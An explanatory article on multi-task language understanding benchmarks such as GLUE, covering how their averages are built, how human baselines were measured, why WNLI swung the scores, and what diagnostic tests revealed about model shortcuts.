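# Multi-task language understanding benchmarks: what they measure and how fast they saturate

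## What a multi-task language benchmark is and why one was wanted

A multi-task language benchmark is a fixed set of language tests for computer models. One test might ask whether a film review is favourable, another whether two questions mean the same thing, and another whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Researchers usually report the results as one number, most often the plain average of the test scores. They have read this number as a measure of natural language understanding (NLU), the ability to work out what a text means.

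*GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation), by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), set the pattern by averaging scores on nine English tasks. SuperGLUE followed in 2019, and later benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench applied the same idea to many more subjects and tasks. For all of them, it is unclear how long the benchmark can distinguish good models from better ones, and whether an average over many tasks measures one general ability at all.

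### The parts of a benchmark

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. They use "task" to mean a problem as a particular dataset specifies it, so a model that does "sentiment analysis" on a benchmark has only labelled one collection of sentences from film reviews.

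The most common task in this field is entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a Stanford dataset for this task, known as SNLI. Online workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one certainly true, one possibly true and one certainly false. The example caption in their instructions was "Two dogs are running through a field." The sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment). "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral). "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment (contradiction).

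Even these labels rest on a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same boat, so Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to a single scene. People also disagree about labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, the researchers collected labels from five people and treated the majority's choice as correct. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%, and an individual's label matched the majority's 89% of the time. An SNLI score therefore measures agreement with most annotators, and a careful human reader would not get 100%.

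SNLI has 550,152 labelled pairs for training a model, 10,000 development pairs for choosing settings, and another 10,000 held back for testing. The test pairs are needed because a model can memorize its training data. One of the simpler classifiers in the same paper labelled 99.7% of its training pairs correctly but only 78.2% of the test pairs, so much of its training accuracy came from memorization.

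A metric turns a model's answers into a number. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, works for SNLI because its three labels are about equally common. It works less well for datasets such as GLUE's collection of paired questions from Quora, where 63% of the pairs differ in meaning. A program that always answers "different" is 63% accurate there but useless. Researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted matches that are real with the share of real matches that the model finds. A program that always answers "different" finds no matches, so its F1 score is zero.

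A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. To enter GLUE's, a team downloads the test sentences, runs its system on them and uploads the predictions to a website, which scores them. For some of the datasets nobody has ever published the correct test answers, so no team can train on them. The site then ranks entries by an aggregate score, the unweighted mean of the task scores (or macro-average). For *N* tasks with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ this is

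(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

Where a task has two metrics, the site averages those first.

### The common task framework

Most of this machinery is older than GLUE, and researchers first built it for one task at a time. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Liberman traces it to a dispute over research funding. In the 1960s John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked work on machine translation and then on speech recognition as engineering without a scientific basis. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote of speech recognition in 1969. Both fields lost much of their American funding.

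Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group there compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and had research groups compete on the same terms. This arrangement, now called the common task framework, combines public training data, competitors, and a referee who scores each entry on data the competitors cannot see.

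Many researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method let newcomers take part with few resources, and it gave funders evidence of slow, steady progress when there was no great breakthrough. Liberman credits it with the many small gains that eventually made speech recognition and translation usable.

In those two fields the score closely tracked what people wanted, since a transcript with fewer wrong words is a better transcript. Entailment is different because hardly anyone needs a machine to sort caption pairs into three categories. Bowman and colleagues wanted the task to test how well models represent meaning, and for that purpose a high score is useful only to the extent that it reflects understanding.

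### One model per task

Before 2018 a researcher typically built a model for one task and judged it on that task's dataset. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) listed the best published results from models trained directly on each of nine sentence tasks. The nine records belonged to four systems. One held the records for film reviews, product reviews, subjectivity and opinion. Another held those for question types and for two versions of a second film-review dataset. The other two systems held one record each, for paraphrase and entailment.

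Such models often failed on text from elsewhere, even when the task was nominally the same. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six strong entailment models on one corpus and tested them on another. They used SNLI, the MultiNLI corpus (whose sentences come from ten genres, fiction and government reports among them), and a smaller corpus called SICK. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average. The results for four of the models after training on SNLI give the flavour:

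| Model | Accuracy on SNLI (%) | On MultiNLI (%) | On SICK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max (encodes each sentence separately) | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| ESIM (compares words across the two sentences) | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| ESIM + ELMo (adds a pretrained language model) | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |
| BERT-base (pretrained, then fine-tuned) | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

BERT-base matched the majority label on SNLI slightly more often than individual human annotators did, but it got little more than half of SICK right.

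Some of these losses are unfair to the models. SICK was assembled partly by automatic means and seems to use a stricter notion of contradiction, so a model can lose points there for having learned SNLI's conventions. This does not explain the fall on MultiNLI, which used nearly the same instructions as SNLI. Part of that fall comes from narrow training text, since SNLI consists of simple photo captions. When the researchers instead trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, the losses shrank to between 3.6 and 11.1 points. Annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in a dataset that let a model guess the label without doing the task, may also contribute. By 2018 several groups had shown that a classifier could often label SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. If SNLI and MultiNLI have different artifacts, a model that relies on one set will do worse on the other.

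*Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020), a later and broader comparison, reported similar results. On SNLI's own test set, several neural models far outscored an older kind of classifier that used hand-designed features, but they scored below it on other datasets. Only BERT stayed above 60%.

### The argument for an average

Wang and colleagues proposed to stop judging systems on one dataset. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both SNLI and GLUE, described the aim in his 2019 talk *Task-Independent Language Understanding*. He wanted a model that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task" and so needs only enough examples to learn what the possible answers are.

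1. People who know a language can use that knowledge on any task that involves the language.
2. A system with general knowledge of a language should therefore do well on many different tasks. That includes tasks with little training data, because the system has only to learn what the task asks for.
3. A system without such knowledge must learn each task from that task's own examples. Given hundreds of thousands of them it may do well, partly through patterns peculiar to the dataset. Given a few hundred it probably will not, and patterns from one dataset are little help on the next.
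4. So an average over varied tasks, some of them short of data, should be higher for systems with shared knowledge than for collections of single-dataset tricks.

Wang and colleagues start from the premise that human understanding of language is "general, flexible, and robust". Raji and colleagues criticize multi-task benchmarks, but grant that a test of whether linguistic knowledge carries over from one task to others would, in principle, measure a specific kind of generality.

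Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an entrant could train a separate model for each of GLUE's tasks, with no outside knowledge, and submit them all. They expected this strategy to be uncompetitive in the end because some of the tasks have little training data. The unweighted mean reinforces this, because a task with 634 training examples counts as much as one with 393,000. It also limits the benefit of improving on a single task. With nine tasks, a trick that adds nine points on one dataset raises the average by one point, while an improvement that adds three points on every dataset raises it by three.

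All of this was an expectation about how scores would behave, and it depends on the tasks being different enough that no single trick works on several of them. Whether the average tracks one ability is a separate and harder question. Wang and colleagues used existing datasets, reasoning that the field had already implicitly agreed they were challenging and interesting.

### SentEval and decaNLP

Two other groups published multi-task evaluations in the same year, and each made a different choice about what to test.

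SentEval was a toolkit from Facebook's AI laboratory for judging sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent sentences. Researchers hoped to find a way to produce vectors that would serve any purpose. The procedure goes back to *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) and its 12 transfer tasks. The toolkit keeps the encoder (the part that turns sentences into vectors) fixed and trains a small classifier on top of the vectors for each task. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier receives *u*, *v*, the absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and the element-by-element product *u*\**v*. Because training changes only the classifier, a good score should reflect what the vectors already contain.

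Conneau and Kiela mainly wanted to standardize evaluation. Research groups had been using their own preprocessing, classifiers and settings on small datasets, where minor differences could change the result, so the published numbers were not always comparable. Under the same setup, models trained directly on each task still outperformed general-purpose encoders on most tasks. On classifying question types, the best general-purpose encoder reached 88.4%, compared with 96.1% for the model trained on the task. Entailment on SICK was an exception, where the general-purpose encoder InferSent scored 86.3% and the model trained on the task scored 84.5%.

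Wang and colleagues had two complaints about SentEval. First, it admits only systems that turn each sentence into a vector separately. The classifier therefore can't match "field" with "couch" in the two dog captions, and the best entailment models depended on that kind of word-by-word comparison. Second, many of its tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis, and some, including question-type classification, were so nearly solved by 2018 that researchers learned little from them.

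McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Natural Language Decathlon* that general models could not emerge while researchers concentrated on a single metric, dataset and task. Their benchmark, decaNLP, rewrites ten tasks, including translation, summarisation, entailment and turning questions into database queries, so that each example has a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context is the English text. For entailment, the context is the premise, and the question gives the hypothesis and asks which of the three labels applies. A single model with no task-specific parts learns all ten tasks together. Its decaScore is the sum of ten metrics, each ranging from 0 to 100, for a maximum of 1,000.

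The best jointly trained model scored 571.7 on the development data. It scored 13.7 on translation, against 25.5 for the same network trained on translation alone, but joint training raised the score for extracting relations never seen in training from 15.6 to 34.7. The joint model also labelled 62% of SNLI pairs correctly without training on SNLI, because its ten tasks included MultiNLI. McCann and colleagues chose a plain sum to avoid arguments about how to weight different metrics, but a plain sum weights them equally, and a point on a translation metric is not obviously worth a point of accuracy.

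Wang and colleagues considered decaNLP more ambitious but less practical than GLUE. GLUE keeps each task in its usual form and accepts any system that can produce predictions for all nine tasks.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

GLUE's openness to any method mattered almost at once, because a new way of building language models took over in the same year, 2018. Labelled examples are scarce and expensive, so the new approach, pretraining, makes use of ordinary text, which is nearly unlimited. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict each next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). The next word in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google hid 15% of the word fragments in each passage and trained their network to recover them from the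 words on both sides, using about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia (*BERT*, 2018).

In the second step, fine-tuning, researchers copy the pretrained network, add a small output layer for the task, and continue training the whole network on that task's labelled examples. For a three-way entailment task, the new layer adds 3 × 1,024, or 3,072, weights to the larger BERT model's roughly 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Fine-tuning for any result in the BERT paper took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised cloud processors. An earlier method, ELMo, used a pretrained model only to supply extra input features to a separate network designed for each task, so much of the custom work remained.

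Pretraining looked like a practical route to the general knowledge in the second premise above. Radford and colleagues improved on the best previous results in 9 of the 12 tasks they tried, using the same basic design for all of them. However, their model did not do best on every small dataset. On RTE, an entailment dataset with about 2,500 training examples, it scored 56.0%, while an older-style model trained on several tasks together scored 61.7%.

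Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, so its aggregate score is an average over several networks that share a pretrained starting point. McCann and colleagues had wanted one set of parameters to handle every task, whereas Wang and colleagues let entrants choose whether to use one set or several.

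## GLUE: nine tasks, one score

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing English datasets. Two of its nine tasks take a single sentence as input, and the other seven take a pair.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
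| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Do two questions from Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
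| RTE | Does one sentence follow from the other? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still hold when a name replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0, so it suits data like CoLA's, where one answer is more common than the other. For STS-B, the two correlations measure how closely a system's similarity scores follow the human ratings. MNLI is the MultiNLI corpus from the transfer experiments described earlier. It has two test sets, one with the same genres as the training data and one with different genres.

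Wang and colleagues had to convert two datasets to fit this format. QNLI comes from a Stanford question-answering dataset that gives each question a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. They paired the question with each sentence of the paragraph and threw out the pairs with few words in common. Their first version had a flaw that let systems solve an easier problem instead, so they released a second.

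WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of sentences that each contain a pronoun readers can interpret only with some knowledge of the world. Microsoft gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. In WNLI the premise is the original sentence, and the hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents. Experts wrote the sentences by hand so that simple word statistics would not help. WNLI's 146 test items were important in much of GLUE's later history.

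### The average and the hidden labels

The best system at GLUE's launch scored 70.0, the average of its nine task scores with every metric multiplied by 100. It got 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI. The other four tasks have two metrics each, which are averaged first, giving 81.2 for MRPC, 73.3 for STS-B, 73.7 for QQP and 74.3 for MNLI.

Averaging the nine task scores treats a point of Matthews correlation as equal to a point of accuracy, though they are different quantities. It also gives WNLI's 146 test items the same total weight as QQP's 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score by about 0.08 points, while one more on QQP has a negligible effect.

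The tasks with unpublished test answers are CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. Wang and colleagues obtained the labels privately from the datasets' creators.

Five of the nine tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and together they make up more than half of the average. The designers expected such small datasets to favour systems that carry knowledge from one task to another. On RTE, for example, the launch systems that trained on each task separately scored between 50.1% and 53.5%, close to chance.

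### What the launch systems could do

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of system. The first was a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, trained separately for each task. The second was the same network trained on all the tasks together, with a separate output layer for each. They tested six variants of each of these two, some with features from pretrained models such as ELMo. The third was an existing sentence encoder, for which they trained only the output layers.

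The best separately trained system scored 66.5, the best sentence encoder 66.2, and the best jointly trained system 70.0. The separately and jointly trained systems shared the same design, with ELMo features and a mechanism for comparing words across the two sentences, so the difference between their scores is the effect of joint training. Joint training helped most on three of the small datasets. The average of the two STS-B metrics rose from 54.0 to 73.3, RTE from 50.4 to 58.9, and the MRPC average from 74.5 to 81.2. Scores on MNLI and QQP, the two largest datasets, fell by two or three points. This is roughly what the designers hoped for, but the systems that used CoVe, a set of features from a translation model, did slightly worse with joint training.

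On WNLI, no system beat a program that always answers "not entailment", the correct answer for 65.1% of the test items. Wang and colleagues therefore entered this guess for every system, so all their systems score exactly 65.1. The development set shares hypotheses with the training set but gives them the opposite label, so a system that memorized the training labels would get these examples wrong.

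### From 70 to 88

Scores rose quickly after that.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best launch system | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT, from Google | about 80 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, from Microsoft | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN with a new method for WNLI | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) attribute the rise in GLUE scores to larger models, more computing power, more data and better network designs. They also think GLUE's variety of tasks and dataset sizes made it well suited to showing the benefits of pretraining.

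MT-DNN started from BERT but was fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks jointly, whereas Devlin and colleagues had fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. Joint training raised the RTE score from 70.1 to 85.1, probably because the RTE classifier could learn from MNLI's much larger set of entailment pairs. This gain accounts for about half of MT-DNN's lead over BERT in May 2019.

### How Nangia and Bowman measured people

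At launch, nobody had measured human performance on the nine tasks by a single method, so it was hard to tell how much room models had to improve. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured it in *Human vs. Muppet*, using crowdworkers without expert training. For each task, a worker read a short set of instructions and practised on 20 examples. Workers had to get at least 65% of these right to continue, which was a low bar because they could look at the answers and then change their own.

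The researchers then drew 500 random items from each test set, or 145 in the case of WNLI, and had five workers label each one. The majority label became the human answer, except on STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. The GLUE organizers scored these answers against the hidden labels, and the result was 87.1.

The score of 87.1 is probably higher than a typical worker's own score, because a majority of five people is usually right more often than one of them. But the workers had hardly any practice, which pushes the figure down, and Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative for this reason. On CoLA the workers scored 66.4, while the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier measurement on 200 sentences.

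On QQP the workers' accuracy was 80.4%, below BERT's 89.3%. BERT is unlikely to have understood the questions better, since it could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 examples and the workers had only 20. Nangia and Bowman also did not have the guidelines behind the Quora labels and could not work out simple instructions that matched them.

One check on the effect of unclear instructions used only the items on which all five workers agreed. The human score on these items was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. The workers moved ahead of BERT on MRPC and stayed behind on QQP, though by much less. Choosing items by human agreement favours the humans, because people are more often right when they all agree. But BERT's score also rose by three points, which suggests that some of the excluded items were ambiguous or badly labelled.

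Nangia and Bowman also put BERT in something closer to the workers' position, by limiting the labelled examples it could train on.

| Training examples per task | BERT's GLUE score | Accuracy on MNLI (same genres) | Accuracy on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 86.6 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

With 500 training examples per task, BERT did worse than the best launch system had done with the full training sets. When cut to 1,000 examples, it fell below the workers on MRPC and QQP. Its score dropped far less on QNLI than on MNLI, and Nangia and Bowman suggest that this is partly because QNLI's text comes from Wikipedia, as did some of BERT's pretraining data. The workers brought a lifetime of English to their 20 examples, but pretraining was meant to give a model something comparable. By this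 test, BERT's general knowledge of English was well short of theirs, and large training sets made up for much of the difference.

### A human lead that came from one task

Nangia and Bowman compared the workers with the best system as of 24 May 2019, an MT-DNN model they call BigBird. The workers led by 3.2 points on average, 87.1 to 83.9, but the scores by task look quite different from what this suggests. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives the mean.

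| Task | Crowdworkers | Best model, May 2019 | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 2.2 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 89.65 | −6.1 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 89.25 | 3.4 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 81.15 | −11.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.65 | 4.75 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 |

The workers beat the best model by 30.8 points on WNLI, which added 30.8 / 9, or 3.4 points, to their lead in the nine-task average. Without WNLI, the workers average 85.9 and the model 86.2. So when Nangia and Bowman wrote their paper, the model had already caught up with the workers on the average of the other eight tasks, and the workers' overall lead came from the model's failure on one small test.

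The QNLI comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the workers labelled the first version of the task and the model was scored on the second, on which BERT had scored 1.6 points higher. Subtracting 1.6 points from the model's QNLI score lowers its eight-task average to 86.0, which is still level with the workers' average.

Crowd workers scored 95.9% on WNLI, one of their best results, so Nangia and Bowman took the models' failure on it as a real weakness of neural networks when they have little data and no easy cues. Some developers had dismissed the task as broken, and Devlin and colleagues left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set".

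Thirteen days later Microsoft passed the baseline, with 87.6. Its team had recast WNLI as a similarity problem, in which a network scores how well the pronoun matches each person or thing it might refer to. This raised the WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0, or from 95 to 130 correct answers out of 146. Because GLUE averages nine tasks, the 23.9-point rise added 2.7 points to the overall score. By July, systems had reached 90.4 on WNLI, which brought the gain to 2.8 points.

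In the text of its announcement, Microsoft gives only the WNLI score and the average for the new system, but the mean of the other eight tasks follows from them:

(9 × 87.6 − 89.0) / 8 = 87.4

That is 1.2 points better than the May model on the same eight tasks and 1.5 points better than the workers. The system that passed the baseline was therefore ahead of the workers on average across those eight tasks, but still about seven points behind them on WNLI. Without the new WNLI method, it would have scored about 84.9 and the baseline would have lasted longer.

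This case is a problem for the argument behind averaging, which is that a trick for one task should do little for a nine-task average. That is normally true, because most tasks have only a few points left to gain, but WNLI had 30. A method for resolving pronouns therefore closed most of the gap between machine and human scores on a measure of general language understanding, though it made no difference on film reviews or Quora questions. Other progress was broader, with BERT improving on the launch systems on every task except WNLI.

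### After the baseline fell

By early July 2019, the best model scored above the human estimate on four of GLUE's nine tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues judged that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress and made a new benchmark with harder tasks. They thought GLUE's broader aims were still far from met, partly because the top models did poorly on its separate diagnostic set.

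Models took longer to match people on every task than on the average score. Microsoft's DeBERTa later reached a GLUE score of 90.8. The last two tasks on which people still led were MNLI and RTE. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* reported that the company's T-NLRv5 model had matched people on both. Its MNLI score was 92.5, against the workers' 92.4. That 0.1-point margin is small compared with the standard error of about 1.2 points for an accuracy of 92% on 500 items.

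### Who still reports GLUE

In 2025 and 2026, GLUE remains a standard test for encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and turn it into numbers that another program can use to classify or search it. Unlike chatbots, encoders do not write text, but they are small and cheap to run. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that people downloaded BERT-base 90 million times in March 2025.

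The format has also spread to other languages. *ltzGLUE* (2026) is a set of similar tasks for Luxembourgish, a language with little labelled data. On tasks that depend on sentence structure, fine-tuned encoders beat large language models prompted with written instructions. The large models were competitive only on a few coarser tasks, mainly topic classification and entailment, and their answers could change from run to run.

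GLUE still separates small English encoders from larger ones. Weller and colleagues trained Ettin, a family of encoders in six sizes, on the same data.

| Parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.2 |
| 32 million | 83.5 |
| 68 million | 87.2 |
| 150 million | 88.9 |
| 400 million | 90.8 |
| 1 billion | 91.6 |

Each of the first two steps roughly doubles the model's size and adds about four points. The last step more than doubles it and adds 0.8 points. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives this flattening as a reason to work on small models, where a better training method can raise the score more. Its 31-million-parameter encoder scored 86.0, compared with 83.5 for the Ettin model of nearly the same size. About four-fifths of that gain came from CoLA and RTE. RTE's development set has fewer than 300 pairs, so the eight-point gain there is about 22 more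 correct answers.

Developers also use GLUE to choose between designs. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) trained ten models from scratch, changing a few things each time, and compared their GLUE scores. Moving from books and Wikipedia to a much larger collection of web text raised the score most, by 3.6%. Two changes lowered the score slightly, but the researchers still kept them because they expected these to help in longer training.

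Scores from these years are not comparable with the old leaderboard. Shtopko et al. and Le Breton et al. both leave out WNLI, average the other eight tasks, and report scores on the development sets, whose labels are public. Averages can also differ widely for the same model. Le Breton et al. list BERT-base at 79.6, and Weller et al. list it at 84.7. About half of the difference comes from QQP, where the lower average uses 71.2, apparently an F1 score, and the higher one uses an accuracy of 91.4.

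Most recent encoder papers leave WNLI out of the GLUE average and use only accuracy for QQP. Calculated this way, the crowdworkers' average is about 87.2. Ettin's 68-million-parameter model, a fifth the size of BERT-large, has the same score. The comparison is rough because the workers labelled test items, while the model was scored on the development sets.

Because the test labels are hidden, researchers who do not want to go through the website choose their settings on the development set and report the score on that same set, which inflates it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, 30 times each, with a new data split and 30 random settings every time. Choosing the settings on the data used for the final score raised RTE accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending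 on the model. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as all of them had the same advantage. It was identical on RTE, and one neighbouring pair changed places on MRPC and CoLA.

Ordinary variation between runs changed the ranking more. A model's accuracy on RTE had a standard deviation of about two points. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, an average of 5.2 changed order from one run to another on RTE and 7.2 on MRPC. GLUE's small tasks can therefore separate RoBERTa-base (73.6% on RTE) from DistilBERT (59.1%), but not reliably from DeBERTa-v3-small (73.1%).

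The best encoders are now closer than that. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares 17 encoders whose GLUE averages run from 84.0 to 91.0. The paper's own model is first, and the largest Ettin model in the comparison is second, at 90.8. A two-point swing on RTE moves an eight-task average by 0.25, more than the gap between the top two. Fregonara and colleagues redrew their data for each run, so scores on one fixed development set should be somewhat steadier, but a 0.2-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better. The same models differ much more on other tests. On one that involves finding the right answer to a mathematics problem among many candidates, the paper's model scores 61.7 and the Ettin model 54.0.

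A high GLUE average is also a poor guide to how well an encoder does on other tasks. DeBERTaV3-large has the best GLUE score in Le Breton and colleagues' comparison, 91.4. The same comparison includes MTEB, which uses 56 datasets to test how well a model's numerical representations work for searching, grouping and comparing texts. DeBERTaV3-large scored 27.1 on MTEB, while the older BERT-large scored 49.1 after the same brief training. Park and colleagues found a milder trade-off within a single encoder design. Their 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.5 on GLUE and 43.5 on BEIR, a search benchmark, when they hid 6% of the words during pretraining. Hiding 50% lowered the GLUE score to 87.5 and raised the BEIR score to 45.0.

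## Diagnostic tests: what high-scoring models had learned

A GLUE average does not show how a system reached its answers. Wang and colleagues therefore published GLUE with a diagnostic set, a small hand-built test sorted by linguistic phenomenon. It has no training data of its own and does not affect a system's rank. Between 2018 and 2020 other groups wrote similar tests, and several found that models with strong scores on GLUE's tasks relied on shortcuts that fail on simple sentences.

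### GLUE's diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues took sentences from news stories, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and academic papers, choosing ones that could illustrate a particular phenomenon. They edited these lightly to make pairs that share most of their words, then labelled each pair twice, with each sentence taking a turn as the premise. Of the resulting 1,100 examples, 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

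The two directions often have different labels, as in this pair on double negation:

- "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying."
- "I have never seen a hummingbird."

A person who has never seen a hummingbird sitting still may have seen dozens in flight, so the first sentence does not entail the second, and the label is neutral. With the sentences reversed, the label is entailment, because a person who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. A system that only checks how many words the sentences share would give the same answer both times and get at least one wrong.

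The examples are tagged for 33 phenomena in four categories. Lexical semantics (368 examples) concerns word meanings, such as whether "dog" implies "animal". Predicate-argument structure (424) concerns who did what to whom. Logic (364) covers words like "not", "or", "if" and "all", and knowledge (284) covers facts about the world. Some examples belong to more than one category.

The three labels are not equally common, so the set uses R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels:

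R₃ = (*s* × *c* − Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ) / √((*s*² − Σ *p*ₖ²) × (*s*² − Σ *t*ₖ²))

Here *s* is the number of examples and *c* the number the system gets right. For each label *k*, *t*ₖ is the number of examples with that correct label, and *p*ₖ is the number of times the system gives it. The subtracted sum corrects for the matches a system would get by chance, given how often it uses each label. A program that always answers "entailment" gets 462 of the 1,100 examples right, or 42%, but it scores zero because the numerator is 1,100 × 462 − 1,100 × 462. A perfect system scores 1, and one that does worse than chance scores below zero.

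The last column of the table translates R₃ into accuracy, on the assumption that a system uses the three labels in their true proportions.

| | R₃ | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 35% |
| Launch system with the highest GLUE score | 0.22 | 49% |
| Best launch system on the diagnostic set | 0.28 | 53% |
| Leading systems, July 2019 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Six language-processing researchers, on 100 examples | 0.80 | 87% |

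By July 2019, the best GLUE average was above the human baseline, but on the diagnostic set the leading systems scored only about halfway between the score from guessing and the human score.

The launch systems also ranked differently on the GLUE tasks and the diagnostic questions. Joint training on all nine tasks produced the best GLUE score, but it lowered the same network's diagnostic score from 0.28 to 0.22. Every system answers the diagnostic questions with the classifier it trained on MNLI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the other tasks interfered with that training.

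### Which phenomena improved

These are the launch scores of the system that reached 0.28 overall:

| Phenomenon | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantifiers | All parakeets have two wings. | My parakeet has two wings. | Yes | 0.85 |
| Double negation | I have never seen a hummingbird not flying. | I have never seen a hummingbird. | No | 0.42 |
| Downward monotonicity | I have no pet squirrels. | I have no pets. | No | −0.03 |
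| Restrictivity | I finished all of my homework due today. | I finished all of my homework. | No | −0.26 |

Wang and colleagues think the high score on universal quantifiers comes largely from cue words such as "all".

A sentence usually stays true when a more general word replaces a specific one, so "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet". Downward monotonicity reverses this pattern, as happens after "no". "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels", but not "I have no pets". The launch systems that compared words across the two sentences detected the substitution but wrongly inferred entailment in the usual direction.

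Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper that, by July 2019, systems had improved on double negation and a few other phenomena that were hard when GLUE launched. Restrictivity remained difficult. On downward monotonicity and disjunction (sentences with "or"), systems could do worse than chance, which suggests they were applying a rule that usually works to sentences where it does not.

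Scores for single phenomena are noisy because each has only a few dozen examples on average. Wang and colleagues advise comparing different models on the same phenomenon rather than one model across phenomena, since some sets of sentences may be harder than others.

### Labels without the premise

Researchers also tested how much of a model's score on the ordinary test sets came from recognizing entailment. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Entailment can't be determined without the premise, but the classifier still labeled 67.0% of test examples correctly on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's same-genre test set and 52.3% on its different-genre test set. Always guessing the most common label gets about 35% right.

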